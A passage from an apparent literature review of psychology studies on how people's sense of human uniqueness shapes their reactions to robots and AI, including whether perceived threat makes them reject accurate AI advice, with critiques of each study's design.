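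The most relevant result for advice comes from Giger and colleagues, who had 100 people watch a video of a robot and rate its warmth and competence. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness rated the robot as less warm (r = −0.34). The correlation with competence was weaker (r = −0.19) and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since people defer to a system because they think it is competent, this is some evidence that a belief in human uniqueness need not stop them from deferring. The evidence is not strong, because with a sample of 100 the true correlation could be anywhere between about zero and −0.37.

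A high score on the scale also doesn't mean that a person feels threatened. Someone who is certain that no robot will ever be conscious may feel less anxious than someone who suspects that robots soon will be. A high score doesn't have to reflect bias either. A philosopher could agree with all five statements for carefully considered reasons and still follow her satnav's directions, because none of the statements concerns whether a machine is likely to be right. Since agreement always raises the score, people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements in general will appear to believe more strongly in human uniqueness than they do.

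### Humanlike AI as a colleague

Most of the studies so far measure only feelings and opinions. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) also measures how willing people say they would be to work with the machine. Yan ran six studies with 1,128 Chinese participants. Each study compared a more humanlike AI with a less humanlike one.

Humanlike cues more often increased people's willingness to work with an AI than reduced it. In one study, the AI was either a human resources assistant with a human name, which wrote in the first person, or an algorithm with a technical label. People found the assistant warmer but were no more willing to work with it. In a similar study, people were more willing to work with a partner called Archie than with a tool called HAP (4.37 against 3.92 out of 7). In three further studies, people imagined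 a more or less humanlike partner and were more willing to work with the humanlike one, by 0.39 to 0.68 standard deviations. In two of these, however, the instructions also described the humanlike partner as more capable and adaptable, which would probably make people more willing to work with it regardless of its likeness to a person.

In Study 4, 178 people each saw one of 12 robot images. Half saw a robot that scored high for human likeness, and half saw one that scored low. Overall, the two groups were about equally willing to work with the robot (3.90 and 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance). But the result depended on how much people felt that robots threatened human uniqueness. For each additional point on the threat scale, willingness to work with the humanlike robots fell by about 0.4 points relative to the others (b = −0.396).

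People whose threat score was one standard deviation above average were 0.72 points less willing to work with the humanlike robots, a statistically reliable difference. People with average scores were 0.26 points less willing, and those one standard deviation below average were 0.20 points more willing, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

The interaction shows that distinctiveness threat and reluctance went together for humanlike robots, but not that either caused the other. The threat may have put people off a humanlike colleague. However, Yan measured it after asking about willingness, so a participant might instead have disliked the look of an android, said she would not want to work with it, and then agreed that robots threaten human uniqueness because she had just turned one down. Yan also considers the possibility that an unsettling image produced both answers. Separating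 these explanations would take an experiment that measured threat beforehand, or raised it in a randomly chosen half of the participants.

People also rated the humanlike robots as less competent (3.70 against 4.16). A reviewer who thought an advisor less competent because of its face would be misjudging its accuracy, which matters more for deference than whether she would enjoy its company. However, the images also differed in realism, familiarity and the jobs the robots seemed built for, so Yan does not attribute the result to human likeness alone. Participants saw no evidence of how any robot actually performed, and they might have judged the robots differently if they had.

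### Machines that outperform people

The experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues is unusual because it varied a robot's appearance and its superiority to humans separately. In it, 311 Americans watched a four-minute documentary-style video about robotics that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its own engineer, or NAO, a humanoid robot that is easy to tell apart from a person. Both robots gave the same interview in the same voice, describing their ability at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. Half of the participants heard that the new robots could outperform humans at these tasks, and the other half heard no comparison with humans.

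When participants heard that robots could outperform humans, those who saw the android felt that robots were a greater threat to jobs, safety and human identity than those who saw NAO did. They were also less supportive of robotics research. Among participants who did not hear this claim, perceived threat did not differ between the two robots, and support for research was, if anything, slightly lower among those who saw NAO.

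Ferrari and colleagues, by contrast, found that androids worried people more than humanoids did, without any mention of the robots' ability. The results may differ because Yogeeswaran and colleagues' two robots were closer to each other in human likeness. In their pilot study, Geminoid HI-2 scored 5.10 out of 7 for being humanlike and NAO scored 4.05, while androids and humanoids in Ferrari and colleagues' pilot were nearly three points apart. Another possible reason is that Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked about robots in general, and a viewer might dislike one android without changing her opinion of robots as a whole.

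Yogeeswaran and colleagues had predicted that superior robots would be less threatening if they looked clearly different from people, because people would not see them as competitors. By that reasoning, a program with no body should pose little threat however good it is, but the reactions to AI's victory at Go that Cha and colleagues studied suggest otherwise. Go may be a special case, though, because its players had long treated it as a test of human intelligence, and few people see checking payment software that way.

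Losing to a machine oneself is different from hearing that robots outperform humanity. In two experiments, psychologists led people to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had. One used a test of cognitive inhibition, the ability to suppress an automatic response, and the other an intelligence test. People who thought the agent had beaten them did better afterwards, as long as they felt no discomfort towards the agent and no threat to themselves.

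Losing to a machine can therefore make people try harder. At the bank, a reviewer whom the system embarrassed last week may read the code a third time and find the flaw it has flagged. Or she may find nothing again and become more confident that the system is wrong. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because the agent competed with people and never advised them. Participants were also responding to a threat to their own standing, which a smarter classmate could pose too.

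A machine may even differ so much from people that its superiority makes them seem more human. But in *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill found that machines with social and emotional abilities seem more human, and that people who encounter them then see other humans as less human. In an experiment in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), 451 people watched the humanoid robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Kim and McGill had earlier found that dancing made the robot seem to have more of a mind. When the robot's other abilities were roughly within the human range, people who saw it dance rated humans as colder and more mechanical, or as less sophisticated and more like animals, than people who saw it do parkour did.

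For other participants, Kim and McGill gave the robot superhuman abilities such as infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. The effect then reversed, and people who saw the robot dance rated humans as more human. Their explanation is that people group a moderately capable robot with themselves, which lowers their view of humans, but contrast themselves with a robot that is obviously a different kind of thing.

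This counts against the idea that any kind of superiority erodes the boundary between humans and machines. But participants rated how human people seemed, not how threatened they felt, so it isn't evidence against superiority threat itself. X-ray vision is also an odd test of superiority, because people's self-respect doesn't depend on having it.

Another of Kim and McGill's experiments is closer to the case of an AI advisor. Its 651 participants each read about a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, a medical program that analysed complex data to make diagnoses, or a simple tool for analysing surveys. Compared with the survey tool, the therapy program made people rate humans as less human, but the diagnostic program did not.

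### When AI makes people more confident

People can feel outperformed only if they believe the machine is better, and in creative work they tend to believe the opposite. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny showed people the same piece of work, attributed either to generative AI or to another survey participant. People rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have done better.

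| Work shown | Attributed to a person | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.24 | 3.71 |
| Drawing | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| Poem | 2.91 | 3.74 |
| Short story | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.03 | 3.05 |

Reich and Teeny attribute the effect to social comparison, in which people judge their own ability against someone else's. Participants thought AI was a less able writer or artist than a person, and felt more able by comparison. The quality of the verse does not explain their encouragement, because the poem was by Robert Frost. The comparison also made some participants more willing to try. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write their own, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had.

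In another experiment, people read a cartoon caption and then wrote one themselves. Those who thought AI had written the original rated their own captions as funnier than the other participants did (3.52 against 3.16). Three outside judges, who did not know which group had written each caption, found no difference in how funny the two groups' captions were.

For the factual paragraph, people rated AI and human authors as about equally able, and the label made no difference to their confidence. Reich and Teeny therefore did not test what happens when people consider AI superior. They collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. Generative AI has improved a great deal since then, so people may now think more highly of its jokes and stories.

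Reich and Teeny did not measure threat, but one of their results makes it less likely that participants rated AI as less creative because they wanted creativity to remain human. In two further experiments, they varied the author's emotional depth or authenticity. People were less confident of their own ability when the author had more of these qualities, and the effect was equally large for AI and human authors. People determined to keep creativity for humans should have resisted such information about AI, but participants revised their opinion of AI much as they revised their opinion of a person.

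Reich and Teeny's findings offer another explanation for some rejected advice. An editor who learns that AI chose a short story for her magazine may overrule it because she thinks AI has poor taste, without feeling that it threatens her or anyone else. If AI's record of choosing stories were better than hers, overruling it would still be a mistake, but she would have made it by misjudging AI's ability, and evidence of that ability might change her mind.

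### From robots to advisors

The system at the bank has no face or body, so the evidence on androids applies to it only loosely. Yan's two experiments with text are more relevant. In them, a human name and role made the AI seem warmer and did not make people less willing to work with it. These results give no reason to expect that friendly prose will provoke much distinctiveness threat, though they don't prove that people will take advice from a chatty program.

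The kind of ability probably affects how threatening a machine's superiority is. Giger and colleagues describe research in which people mostly name emotion and interpersonal warmth as what separates them from machines. People think logic and rationality separate them from other animals, and they already credit robots with a good deal of memory and other mental ability. In another experiment covered in the same review, people were more uncomfortable with the idea of robots replacing them in emotional work than in cognitive work. A machine that reads code better than a person may therefore do little to threaten people's sense of what is distinctively human, but one that gave better moral advice or wrote better letters of condolence would threaten it more.

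A difficulty for the whole hypothesis is that people should feel most threatened when AI outperforms them at creative or emotional tasks, but they tend to assume that AI is worse at these tasks. They more readily accept that AI is good at factual and technical tasks, which may matter less to them. Superiority threat would then be strongest when people value an ability as distinctively human and the evidence that AI is better at it has become hard to ignore. AI's recent successes in mathematics could be such a case for mathematicians, though their profession's standing would also be at stake.

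None of the experiments on superiority tested how people respond when an advisor contradicts them and turns out to be right. Yogeeswaran and colleagues' participants heard a robot boast, and the people who took the inhibition and intelligence tests were told a score. The bank's reviewer has read the code, made up her mind and signed a decision. The system then contradicts her about one line of code, and a week later tests show that it was right. She encounters no claim about humanity unless the system's makers advertise it as "better than human".

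That experience may well hurt more than watching a video about tennis-playing robots, but it would also hurt if a colleague had found the flaw. To show that reviewers felt a threat to human uniqueness, an experimenter would have to give some of them an AI advisor and others a human advisor with the same record, and measure how threatened they felt before they decided whether to accept the advice.

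## How people defend the difference between humans and machines

A reviewer who feels threatened by an AI system can defend the difference between humans and machines without refusing the system's advice. She could decide that reading code was never an important part of being human, or that the system doesn't really understand what it reads. She could also think less of what AI produces, or of colleagues who use it. Psychologists have studied each of these defenses, mostly with rating scales. Unlike competence denial, none of them requires her to think the system is wrong about the flaw.

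### Redefining what makes people human

When a group cannot win a comparison with another group, its members may compare something else instead. Pupils at a school with poor exam results, for example, may take pride in how friendly it is. Social identity theorists call this social creativity, and Santoro and Monin (2023) tested whether news about AI prompts it. They became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they noticed that people who discussed such milestones often seemed defensive and brought up what AI could not yet do.

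Researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, communicating, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. The 200 people surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

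In the main test, about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin named this the AI Effect.

The five studies had 5,111 participants. Two tested whether the effect came merely from thinking of a non-human thing as humanlike, or from participants guessing what the experimenters hoped to find. The effect appeared every time participants heard about AI's progress, even when the experimenters only mentioned it.

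Santoro and Monin expected people who had read about AI to see the attributes it shares with humans as less central to human nature. These people did put more emphasis on what machines lack, but they still considered logic just as central.

The AI Effect does not by itself show that people felt threatened when they read about AI. They may have compared humans with AI when asked what makes people human. Humour separates people from AI better than logic does, so they could have rated humour higher without being bothered by what AI can do.

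Cha and colleagues came closer to testing the role of threat. Their preliminary study found that the human champion's defeat at Go threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. When prompted to compare humans with machines, people tended to rate emotional responsiveness as uniquely human and as something humans are better at. In the last study, feeling that humans were no longer distinctive in reasoning led people to value attributes such as emotional responsiveness more.

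In *Unity without uniformity*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that drawing people's attention to generative AI similarly led them to stress the aspects of the human mind that set it apart. The response was stronger among people with anthropocentric beliefs, who put humans above everything else. A defense of humanity should produce that difference, although Ferrari and colleagues did not find it in reactions to androids.

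Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI. They also expect AI to share more of the distinctively human attributes as it improves, leaving people fewer to emphasise.

### Giving up abilities to machines

Some experiments suggest that people do make concessions. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments on agency, the capacity to think and act, with a total of 920 Chinese participants. The first experiment split 240 people into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, and the third read nothing.

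Everyone then rated seven abilities related to agency, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 among those who had read about highly capable robots, 5.20 among those who had read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who had read nothing. All three averages were above the midpoint of 4, so on average each group still considered agency more essential for humans.

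The second experiment, with 350 people, also measured distinctiveness threat, which averaged 5.10 out of 7 among people who had read about highly capable robots and 4.09 among the rest. Reading about highly capable robots again led people to rate agency as less essential for humans, but did not change their ratings of experience, which covers desires, emotions and personality. Distinctiveness threat accounted for part of the change in the agency ratings, though the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero.

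In the third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, or that robots worked too differently from humans for their behaviour to show it. Distinctiveness threat averaged 5.66 in the first group and 4.02 in the second, a large difference. Agency ratings also differed in the expected direction, but the text people read explained only about 1% of the variation.

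This experiment varied threat directly, but the text used to raise threat also described robots as having agency much like a human's. A reader who believed the text could conclude, without feeling threatened, that agency no longer distinguishes people from robots very much.

The rating scale is another problem. Someone who learns that ChatGPT plans well may decide that planning is essential for ChatGPT, which lowers her score even if she values planning in people as much as before. This may be why the results differ from those of Santoro and Monin, who asked only how essential each attribute is to being human. The paper suggests that the results differ because Santoro and Monin's list included abilities that people had long ago granted to machines, such as computation. However, communication appears in both studies.

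Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked 133 people about agency (the capacity to think) and experience (the capacity to feel) before and after they saw a language model's answers. Afterwards, people rated both capacities more highly in themselves but considered them less uniquely human. The result for experience runs against the AI Effect, which would lead people to claim experience for humans. In a summary of the study, the developmental psychologist pilyoung suggests that people may protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves directly. If so, they protected their view of themselves more than their view of humans as unique.

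Kim and McGill's work on dancing robots also shows that people do not always defend the boundary between humans and machines. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that people in this research who had seen robots behave emotionally were more likely to support inhumane workplace practices, such as replacing employees' meals with shakes.

People may also change which human abilities they value to protect their careers. In *Great Work*, Lewis (2025) summarises nine studies by Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki, with 2,320 participants. People who felt that automation threatened their career prospects prioritised creative skills over technical and social ones. This is a response to realistic threat. In PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, Gamez-Djokic explains that people seem to see creativity as a skill that complements new technology,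 rather than simply valuing whatever they think AI can't do. Santoro and Monin's readers, by contrast, gave more importance to relationships and morality, which don't obviously help people stay employed.

### Denying machines an inner life

People can accept that a machine behaves exactly like a human and still insist that something is missing. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed people photographs of humans and told some of them that they were seeing an advanced robot. In one of the six studies, the researchers said that such robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could do everything human employees do at work. The table gives average ratings from three of the studies.

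| Average rating (0 to 10) | Described as human | Described as a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: comfort with the person or robot | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| Study 2: comfort shopping at its pharmacy | 9.11 | 5.35 |
| Study 2: has consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| Study 3: is a living, biological being | 7.62 | 0.95 |
| Study 3: has consciousness, a soul, empathy and a sense of meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
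| Study 3: expected service in its shop | 6.83 | 5.27 |

The robot label removed most of the inner life that people saw in the photograph, but it had a much smaller effect on the service they expected. The shop in Study 3 sold health products, and the employee would answer questions and give advice. People can therefore think that an advisor has no soul and still expect it to be fairly useful. (The average participant gave a human woman only 7.62 for being a living, biological being, so some of them may have answered carelessly or suspected a trick.)

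De Freitas and colleagues attribute the low ratings to people's motive to favour their own species. They compare this to speciesism towards animals, in which people give an animal less moral worth because of its species. As with Giger and colleagues' scale, though, the answers need not reflect bias, since some philosophers think consciousness depends on biology.

Two of the other studies provide better evidence of a motive. In one, 610 people answered questions two days before the experiment, such as whether robots will always count for less morally than humans. The robot label lowered expectations of service by 1.27 points among the 65% who scored highest on this scale, but made no reliable difference among the rest. Even this may not reflect a motive, because people may think robots count for less out of a sincere belief that robots feel nothing.

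In the other study, people who had read that robots worked in hazardous conditions were more inclined to deny that the robots could understand being harmed, and then felt less moral concern for them. Meat eaters similarly play down what animals can feel. This denial is motivated, but it protects people's consciences more than their sense of being special.

Another study by De Freitas and colleagues is evidence against a simple link between threat and rejection. In it, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could be conscious reported more distinctiveness threat (5.06 against 4.08 out of 10), but they were also more comfortable with the idea of shopping in a store staffed by robots (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in a robot as a companion. The two groups did not differ in how much they thought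 robots threatened jobs or safety.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people's preference for robots with a mind outweighs the threat. The threat may still have reduced comfort by a smaller amount, but this design could not detect that. The result also fits poorly with Grundke and colleagues' finding that people found a robot eerier when they read that it could think and feel. One difference is that De Freitas and colleagues asked about robots in shops and restaurants, where a friendly manner is part of the job.

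In *Dimensions of AI de-anthropomorphization based on impression integration theory*, Li, Huang and Ni observe that users often deny AI's humanlike qualities despite its humanlike design, and they distinguish cognitive from emotional denial. Cognitive denial is closer to a judgment of competence. Monin describes a common example, in which people respond to each new advance by saying it isn't real intelligence, "just mimicry and pattern matching". Even this belief need not affect the decision at the bank. A reviewer who is sure that the system only matches patterns may still block the change, because pattern matching is a good way to find flaws.

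### Devaluing what AI makes

People also think less of creative writing when they believe that AI wrote it or helped to write it. Raj, Berg and Seamans found this in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). In a typical experiment, each participant read one of a few short pieces, and the researchers varied only what they said about its author. The average penalty was 6.2%, according to the business school Michigan Ross.

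Readers penalize writing they believe is by AI even when the writing is good. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues used stories that had won a human writing competition, and readers still liked them less if they thought AI had written them. Having people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities did not reduce the penalty.

If distinctiveness threat caused the penalty, a more humanlike AI author should have made it worse. Raj and colleagues tested this by giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture. The penalty grew in one experiment but not in two attempts to repeat the result. The researchers also measured identity threat in those two attempts, and it did not account for the penalty. Perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty in both, and in every other experiment that measured it.

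Raj and colleagues' results are weak support for the idea that people rate AI work lower to defend humanity, because other motives could also lower the ratings. A reader who values a poem about grief because somebody grieved has a reason to value it less when she learns that nobody did. This preference can be reasonable, and she can hold it without feeling threatened. A general fondness for human work would also lower the ratings.

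Authenticity also matters less for advice. The flaw in the payment software is the same whether a person or an AI finds it. An editor might reasonably decline to publish a story written by AI, but that gives her no reason to ignore AI's advice about which of two stories by people her readers will prefer.

### Devaluing people who use AI

People who take advice from AI may lose standing with others. Dang and Liu (2024) found in *Extended artificial intelligence aversion* that people attribute less humanness to those who seek advice from AI than to those who ask a human expert. Their supplement, *Extended AI Aversion*, describes three studies in which a person called Zhang needs a wedding present for a friend, reading material for an essay or a medical diagnosis.

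Dang and Liu recruited participants through a Chinese survey platform and asked them to rate Zhang on sociable traits, such as being friendly and trusting, and mature traits, such as being rational and open-minded. In two of the studies, participants also said how willing they would be to help Zhang.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Zhang asked AI | Zhang asked a human |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding present (250 people): sociable traits | 5.26 | 6.05 |
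| Wedding present: mature traits | 5.52 | 6.01 |
| Essay (300 people): sociable traits | 5.22 | 5.76 |
| Essay: mature traits | 5.42 | 5.73 |
| Essay: willingness to help | 4.73 | 5.17 |
| Diagnosis (297 people): sociable traits | 5.41 | 5.70 |
| Diagnosis: mature traits | 5.71 | 5.74 |
| Diagnosis: willingness to help | 5.31 | 5.24 |

The penalty was largest for the wedding present and smallest for the diagnosis, where people considered Zhang just as mature and were just as willing to help. Choosing a present is supposed to take some thought about a friend, but a patient mainly wants a correct diagnosis.

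Dang and Liu suggest that AI users are penalized because people see them as less similar to themselves, especially people who dislike AI. In the study about the wedding present, however, they measured similarity by asking participants whether they would seek advice or choose a gift as Zhang did, so the answers may show little more than that some participants would not have used ChatGPT. In another study, participants also thought it less appropriate to ask AI about a wedding present, which accounted for part of the penalty.

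Effort could also matter, because writing to a professor takes more work than typing a question into ChatGPT. Comparing the ChatGPT user with someone who used a search engine would help separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of shortcuts. The studies did not measure whether participants felt that AI threatened human uniqueness.

The bank's reviewer might worry more about looking incompetent than unfriendly. In another of Dang and Liu's studies, participants wrote about a manager who used either an algorithm or a human resources specialist to review job interviews. They used fewer competence words, such as "able" and "confident", when the manager used the algorithm, but about as many warmth words.

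This suggests another reason people might not use AI advice. The reviewer might believe the system and still approve the change to protect her own reputation, because she does not want her colleagues to think that a machine does her job for her. She might act differently if nobody could see whose verdict she had followed. This is consistent with the behavior of Pal and colleagues' students, who used AI partly because nobody was watching. But Dang and Liu studied how observers judge AI users, and did not test whether people refuse good advice to avoid being judged.

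### What redefinition could mean for advice

Redefining humanity could make people more willing to take AI's advice on some subjects and less willing on others. This is an inference, because none of the studies of redefinition gave participants advice to accept or refuse. If people come to think of logic and memory as things that machines do, a machine's corrections should hurt less, just as most people don't mind being corrected by a calculator. If they also come to see morality and meaning as the core of being human, they may be more resistant to AI's advice on whether to report a colleague or how to comfort a friend.

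There is better evidence that people place more weight on distinctively human attributes than that they place less weight on the others. Santoro and Monin's readers did not downgrade logic, so the more doubtful half of the inference is that people will be more willing to defer on logical questions.

Someone who considers morality essential to being human won't necessarily resist AI's moral advice either, because she can still admit that she often gets moral questions wrong. Cha and colleagues' participants went further and rated humans as superior to machines in emotional responsiveness. Someone who believes this has a reason to discount AI's advice about feelings, whether or not the belief is true of the system she is using.

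An experimenter could test the inference by having people read about either AI or trees, then answer questions before and after seeing advice. Some people would get the advice from an AI and others from a human with the same track record. Half of the questions could be logic puzzles, and half could be about feelings but have checkable answers, such as which of two jokes a large audience preferred. If the inference is right, reading about AI should make people rely less on the AI's advice for the questions about feelings, but equally or more on its advice for the puzzles. It should not change how much they rely on the human's advice.

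## Whether the threat makes people reject good AI advice

The bank's reviewer might feel threatened by the AI system and refuse its correct verdict, or she might feel just as threatened and block the change anyway. To find out whether the threat makes people refuse, an experiment would have to meet four conditions:

- The experimenter raises human uniqueness threat in a randomly chosen half of the participants, instead of only measuring who feels it.
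- Participants know that the AI is more accurate than they are.
- They make real decisions and earn more for correct ones.
- Other participants get the same advice from a human advisor with the same record.

Each condition rules out a different explanation for refusal. Without random assignment, a bad experience with a chatbot could make someone both fear AI and ignore its advice. If participants don't know that the AI is better, refusing its advice may be reasonable. If the choice is hypothetical, people can express a dislike that they would set aside if money were at stake. Without a human advisor for comparison, an ordinary dislike of being corrected can look like a reaction to machines.

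Experimenters can't easily raise the threat without also changing what people believe about the advisor. Telling people that AI outperforms humans may threaten them, but it also gives them a reason to take the AI's advice. If the two effects cancelled out, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the threat did nothing. A better design would raise the threat by telling people about AI's skill at something unrelated, such as writing poetry, and then show everyone the same record of the AI's fraud predictions.

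No published experiment appears to have increased people's sense that human uniqueness is under threat and then measured how much weight they gave to advice. The evidence comes from studies that meet some of the four conditions, often loosely.

### Zero-sum beliefs about people and machines

Wang traced aversion to AI back to zero-sum beliefs in ten studies, which come closest to covering the whole hypothesis. Wang found that people defend against the threat not only by denying AI's competence but also by refusing to identify with AI, which probably means refusing to see it as one of "us".

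The effect was stronger when the AI was superior and when the task was one that both humans and AI do. It was weaker when the task was dangerous. Identity could explain this, since few people's pride depends on dangerous work such as clearing landmines, but people also have a practical reason to want a machine to do that work. Checking code is a safe task that people and AI both do, and the bank's system is better at it, so by Wang's account the effect should be close to its strongest for the reviewer.

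Wang presented the studies as a poster at a psychology convention in May 2026. The published abstract gives no designs, sample sizes or effect sizes, and no full paper seems to be out yet. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the studies meet any of the four conditions, or whether any participants received advice.

Wang claims that zero-sum beliefs cause aversion, which suggests that at least one study changed people's beliefs. But a person who comes to think that AI gains at human expense has a reason to oppose it even if she doesn't feel that her identity is threatened. A union official, for example, might oppose AI to protect her members' wages.

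Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis studied zero-sum beliefs about autonomy, the capacity to start and carry out actions independently. Their paper, *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, reports two surveys of representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media, with 39,004 participants in total. Most respondents believed that people lose autonomy when technology gains it, and this belief made them more averse to adopting new technology.

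In an earlier version of this research, Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis (2023), in *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products*, pointed out that such products often increase their owners' autonomy by saving time and doing chores. A robot lawnmower that decides when to cut the grass, for example, gives its owner more free time to use as they choose. But people may not feel more autonomous. Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016), in *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March*, varied how autonomous a smart product was and found that people felt more disempowered when it was more autonomous, and that this feeling was linked to weaker intentions to adopt it.

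Losing control to a lawnmower is a realistic threat, and people can resent it without defending humankind. The findings also apply better to machines that act than to those that only advise, such as the bank's system, unless managers expect reviewers to follow every recommendation.

### Help that nobody asked for

People may also feel threatened by an advisor that offers help unasked. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, had 761 full-time US workers imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor for help, and others imagined one of these helpers offering it unprompted.

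Participants then rated how willing they were to accept the help. They also rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves as competent and independent (self-threat), using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

| Average rating | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Asked Taylor for help | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Asked ChatGPT for help | 2.37 | 5.43 |
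| Taylor offered unprompted | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT offered unprompted | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help (2.76 against 2.10 on average). People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, expected less benefit from it and thought they were less likely to use the helper again. But unrequested help raised self-threat more when it came from Taylor, the human helper (a full point), than when it came from ChatGPT (a third of a point).

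ChatGPT was more threatening than a human helper only when people had asked for help. Harari and Amir suggest that people usually find it easier to accept a favor from a colleague because colleagues help each other, and that people have no such relationship with an AI.

Self-threat explains only part of people's reluctance to use ChatGPT. When help was offered unprompted, people found ChatGPT no more threatening than Taylor, yet they were about half a point less willing to accept its help. When people had asked for help, they found ChatGPT 0.54 points more threatening than Taylor and were 0.81 points less willing to accept its help. Harari and Amir estimate that willingness fell by 0.42 points for each additional point of self-threat, so the extra threat would account for about 0.23 of the 0.81 points. Doubts about ChatGPT's ability, worries about uploading a client's data or a preference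 for working with people could account for the rest.

In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Self-threat averaged 2.47 among those who asked it for help, 2.93 among those it offered to help, and 2.84 among those it gave a draft without asking. The AI was no less threatening when it waited for permission than when it went ahead without it. The bank's system also gives its verdicts unasked, and the reviewer might resent this as she would a colleague who kept reading over her shoulder.

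Harari and Amir compared AI with a human helper, but their experiments don't meet the other three conditions. Participants felt a threat to their own competence, not to humankind. They never saw any help, so they could not know whether it was good, and they only predicted what they would do.

Harari and Amir also cite earlier research in which unsolicited help was especially threatening when it came from people of higher status. They cite another study, by Diebel and colleagues, in which proactive AI made people feel less competent, particularly when it showed a lot of knowledge. Help from a very capable AI may therefore be threatening, but so may help from a senior colleague.

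### An AI label that raised threat but not reluctance

Gabbiadini and colleagues came closer to manipulating a threat to human identity. They showed participants a nine-second clip of a basketball going through a hoop. They told some that OpenAI's video generator Sora had made the clip and others that a professional had filmed it. Two other groups saw a flawed clip. The ball passed through the rim in the AI version, and the picture was shaky and pixelated in the human version.

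The AI label raised negative emotions from 1.88 to 2.65 out of 7 and identity threat from 3.53 to 4.20. The quality of the clip made no reliable difference to either. The label also made no reliable difference to realistic threat, intergroup anxiety or intentions to use AI tools.

The label therefore made people feel that human identity was more at risk, but it did not make them measurably less willing to use AI. In their discussion, Gabbiadini and colleagues write that people who saw AI content reported lower intentions to use AI, but their comparison of the groups found no difference. That result does not rule out an effect, because a study with 138 participants would often miss one smaller than about half a standard deviation. The researchers also excluded 37 people who were wrong about who had made the video, which could have left the groups less comparable.

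This is consistent with the indirect path from the label to weaker intentions, through negative emotions and then intergroup anxiety, because such a path can be statistically reliable even when the overall difference is not. That can happen, for instance, if another reaction to the label strengthens intentions. Once the analysis included anxiety, identity threat did not predict intentions.

The experiment cannot show that anxiety weakened people's intentions to use AI, because Gabbiadini and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the AI label, not who felt anxious. Because of that random assignment, the label very probably caused the difference in emotions. Anxiety may have made people less willing to use AI. But people who did not want to use AI may also have reported anxiety because it seemed to justify their reluctance, or an older dislike of AI may have caused both answers.

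Their own data give some support to the idea of an older dislike. Participants had rated their general attitudes to AI before they saw the video. More favorable attitudes went with less anxiety (a correlation of −0.69) and stronger intentions (0.63), while anxiety and intentions correlated at −0.55. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how closely anxiety and intentions would go together among people with the same attitudes:

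(−0.55 − (−0.69 × 0.63)) / √((1 − 0.69²)(1 − 0.63²)) ≈ −0.21

More than half of the correlation disappears. The same calculation for identity threat, which correlated with intentions at −0.22, leaves no negative correlation. Gabbiadini and colleagues' main analysis adjusted for age, gender and education, but not for these attitudes. The calculation doesn't rule out an effect of anxiety, though, because some people's unfavorable attitudes may come from long-standing anxiety about AI.

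Identity threat and realistic threat also correlated at 0.80 in this sample, which makes it hard to separate their effects in an analysis that includes both.

Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest measuring reactions at several points in time, or manipulating anxiety or threat. Repeated measurement would show which reaction came first, but an existing dislike of AI could still cause anxiety first and reluctance later. Only an experiment with random assignment would rule out that explanation.

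### When people know how accurate the AI is

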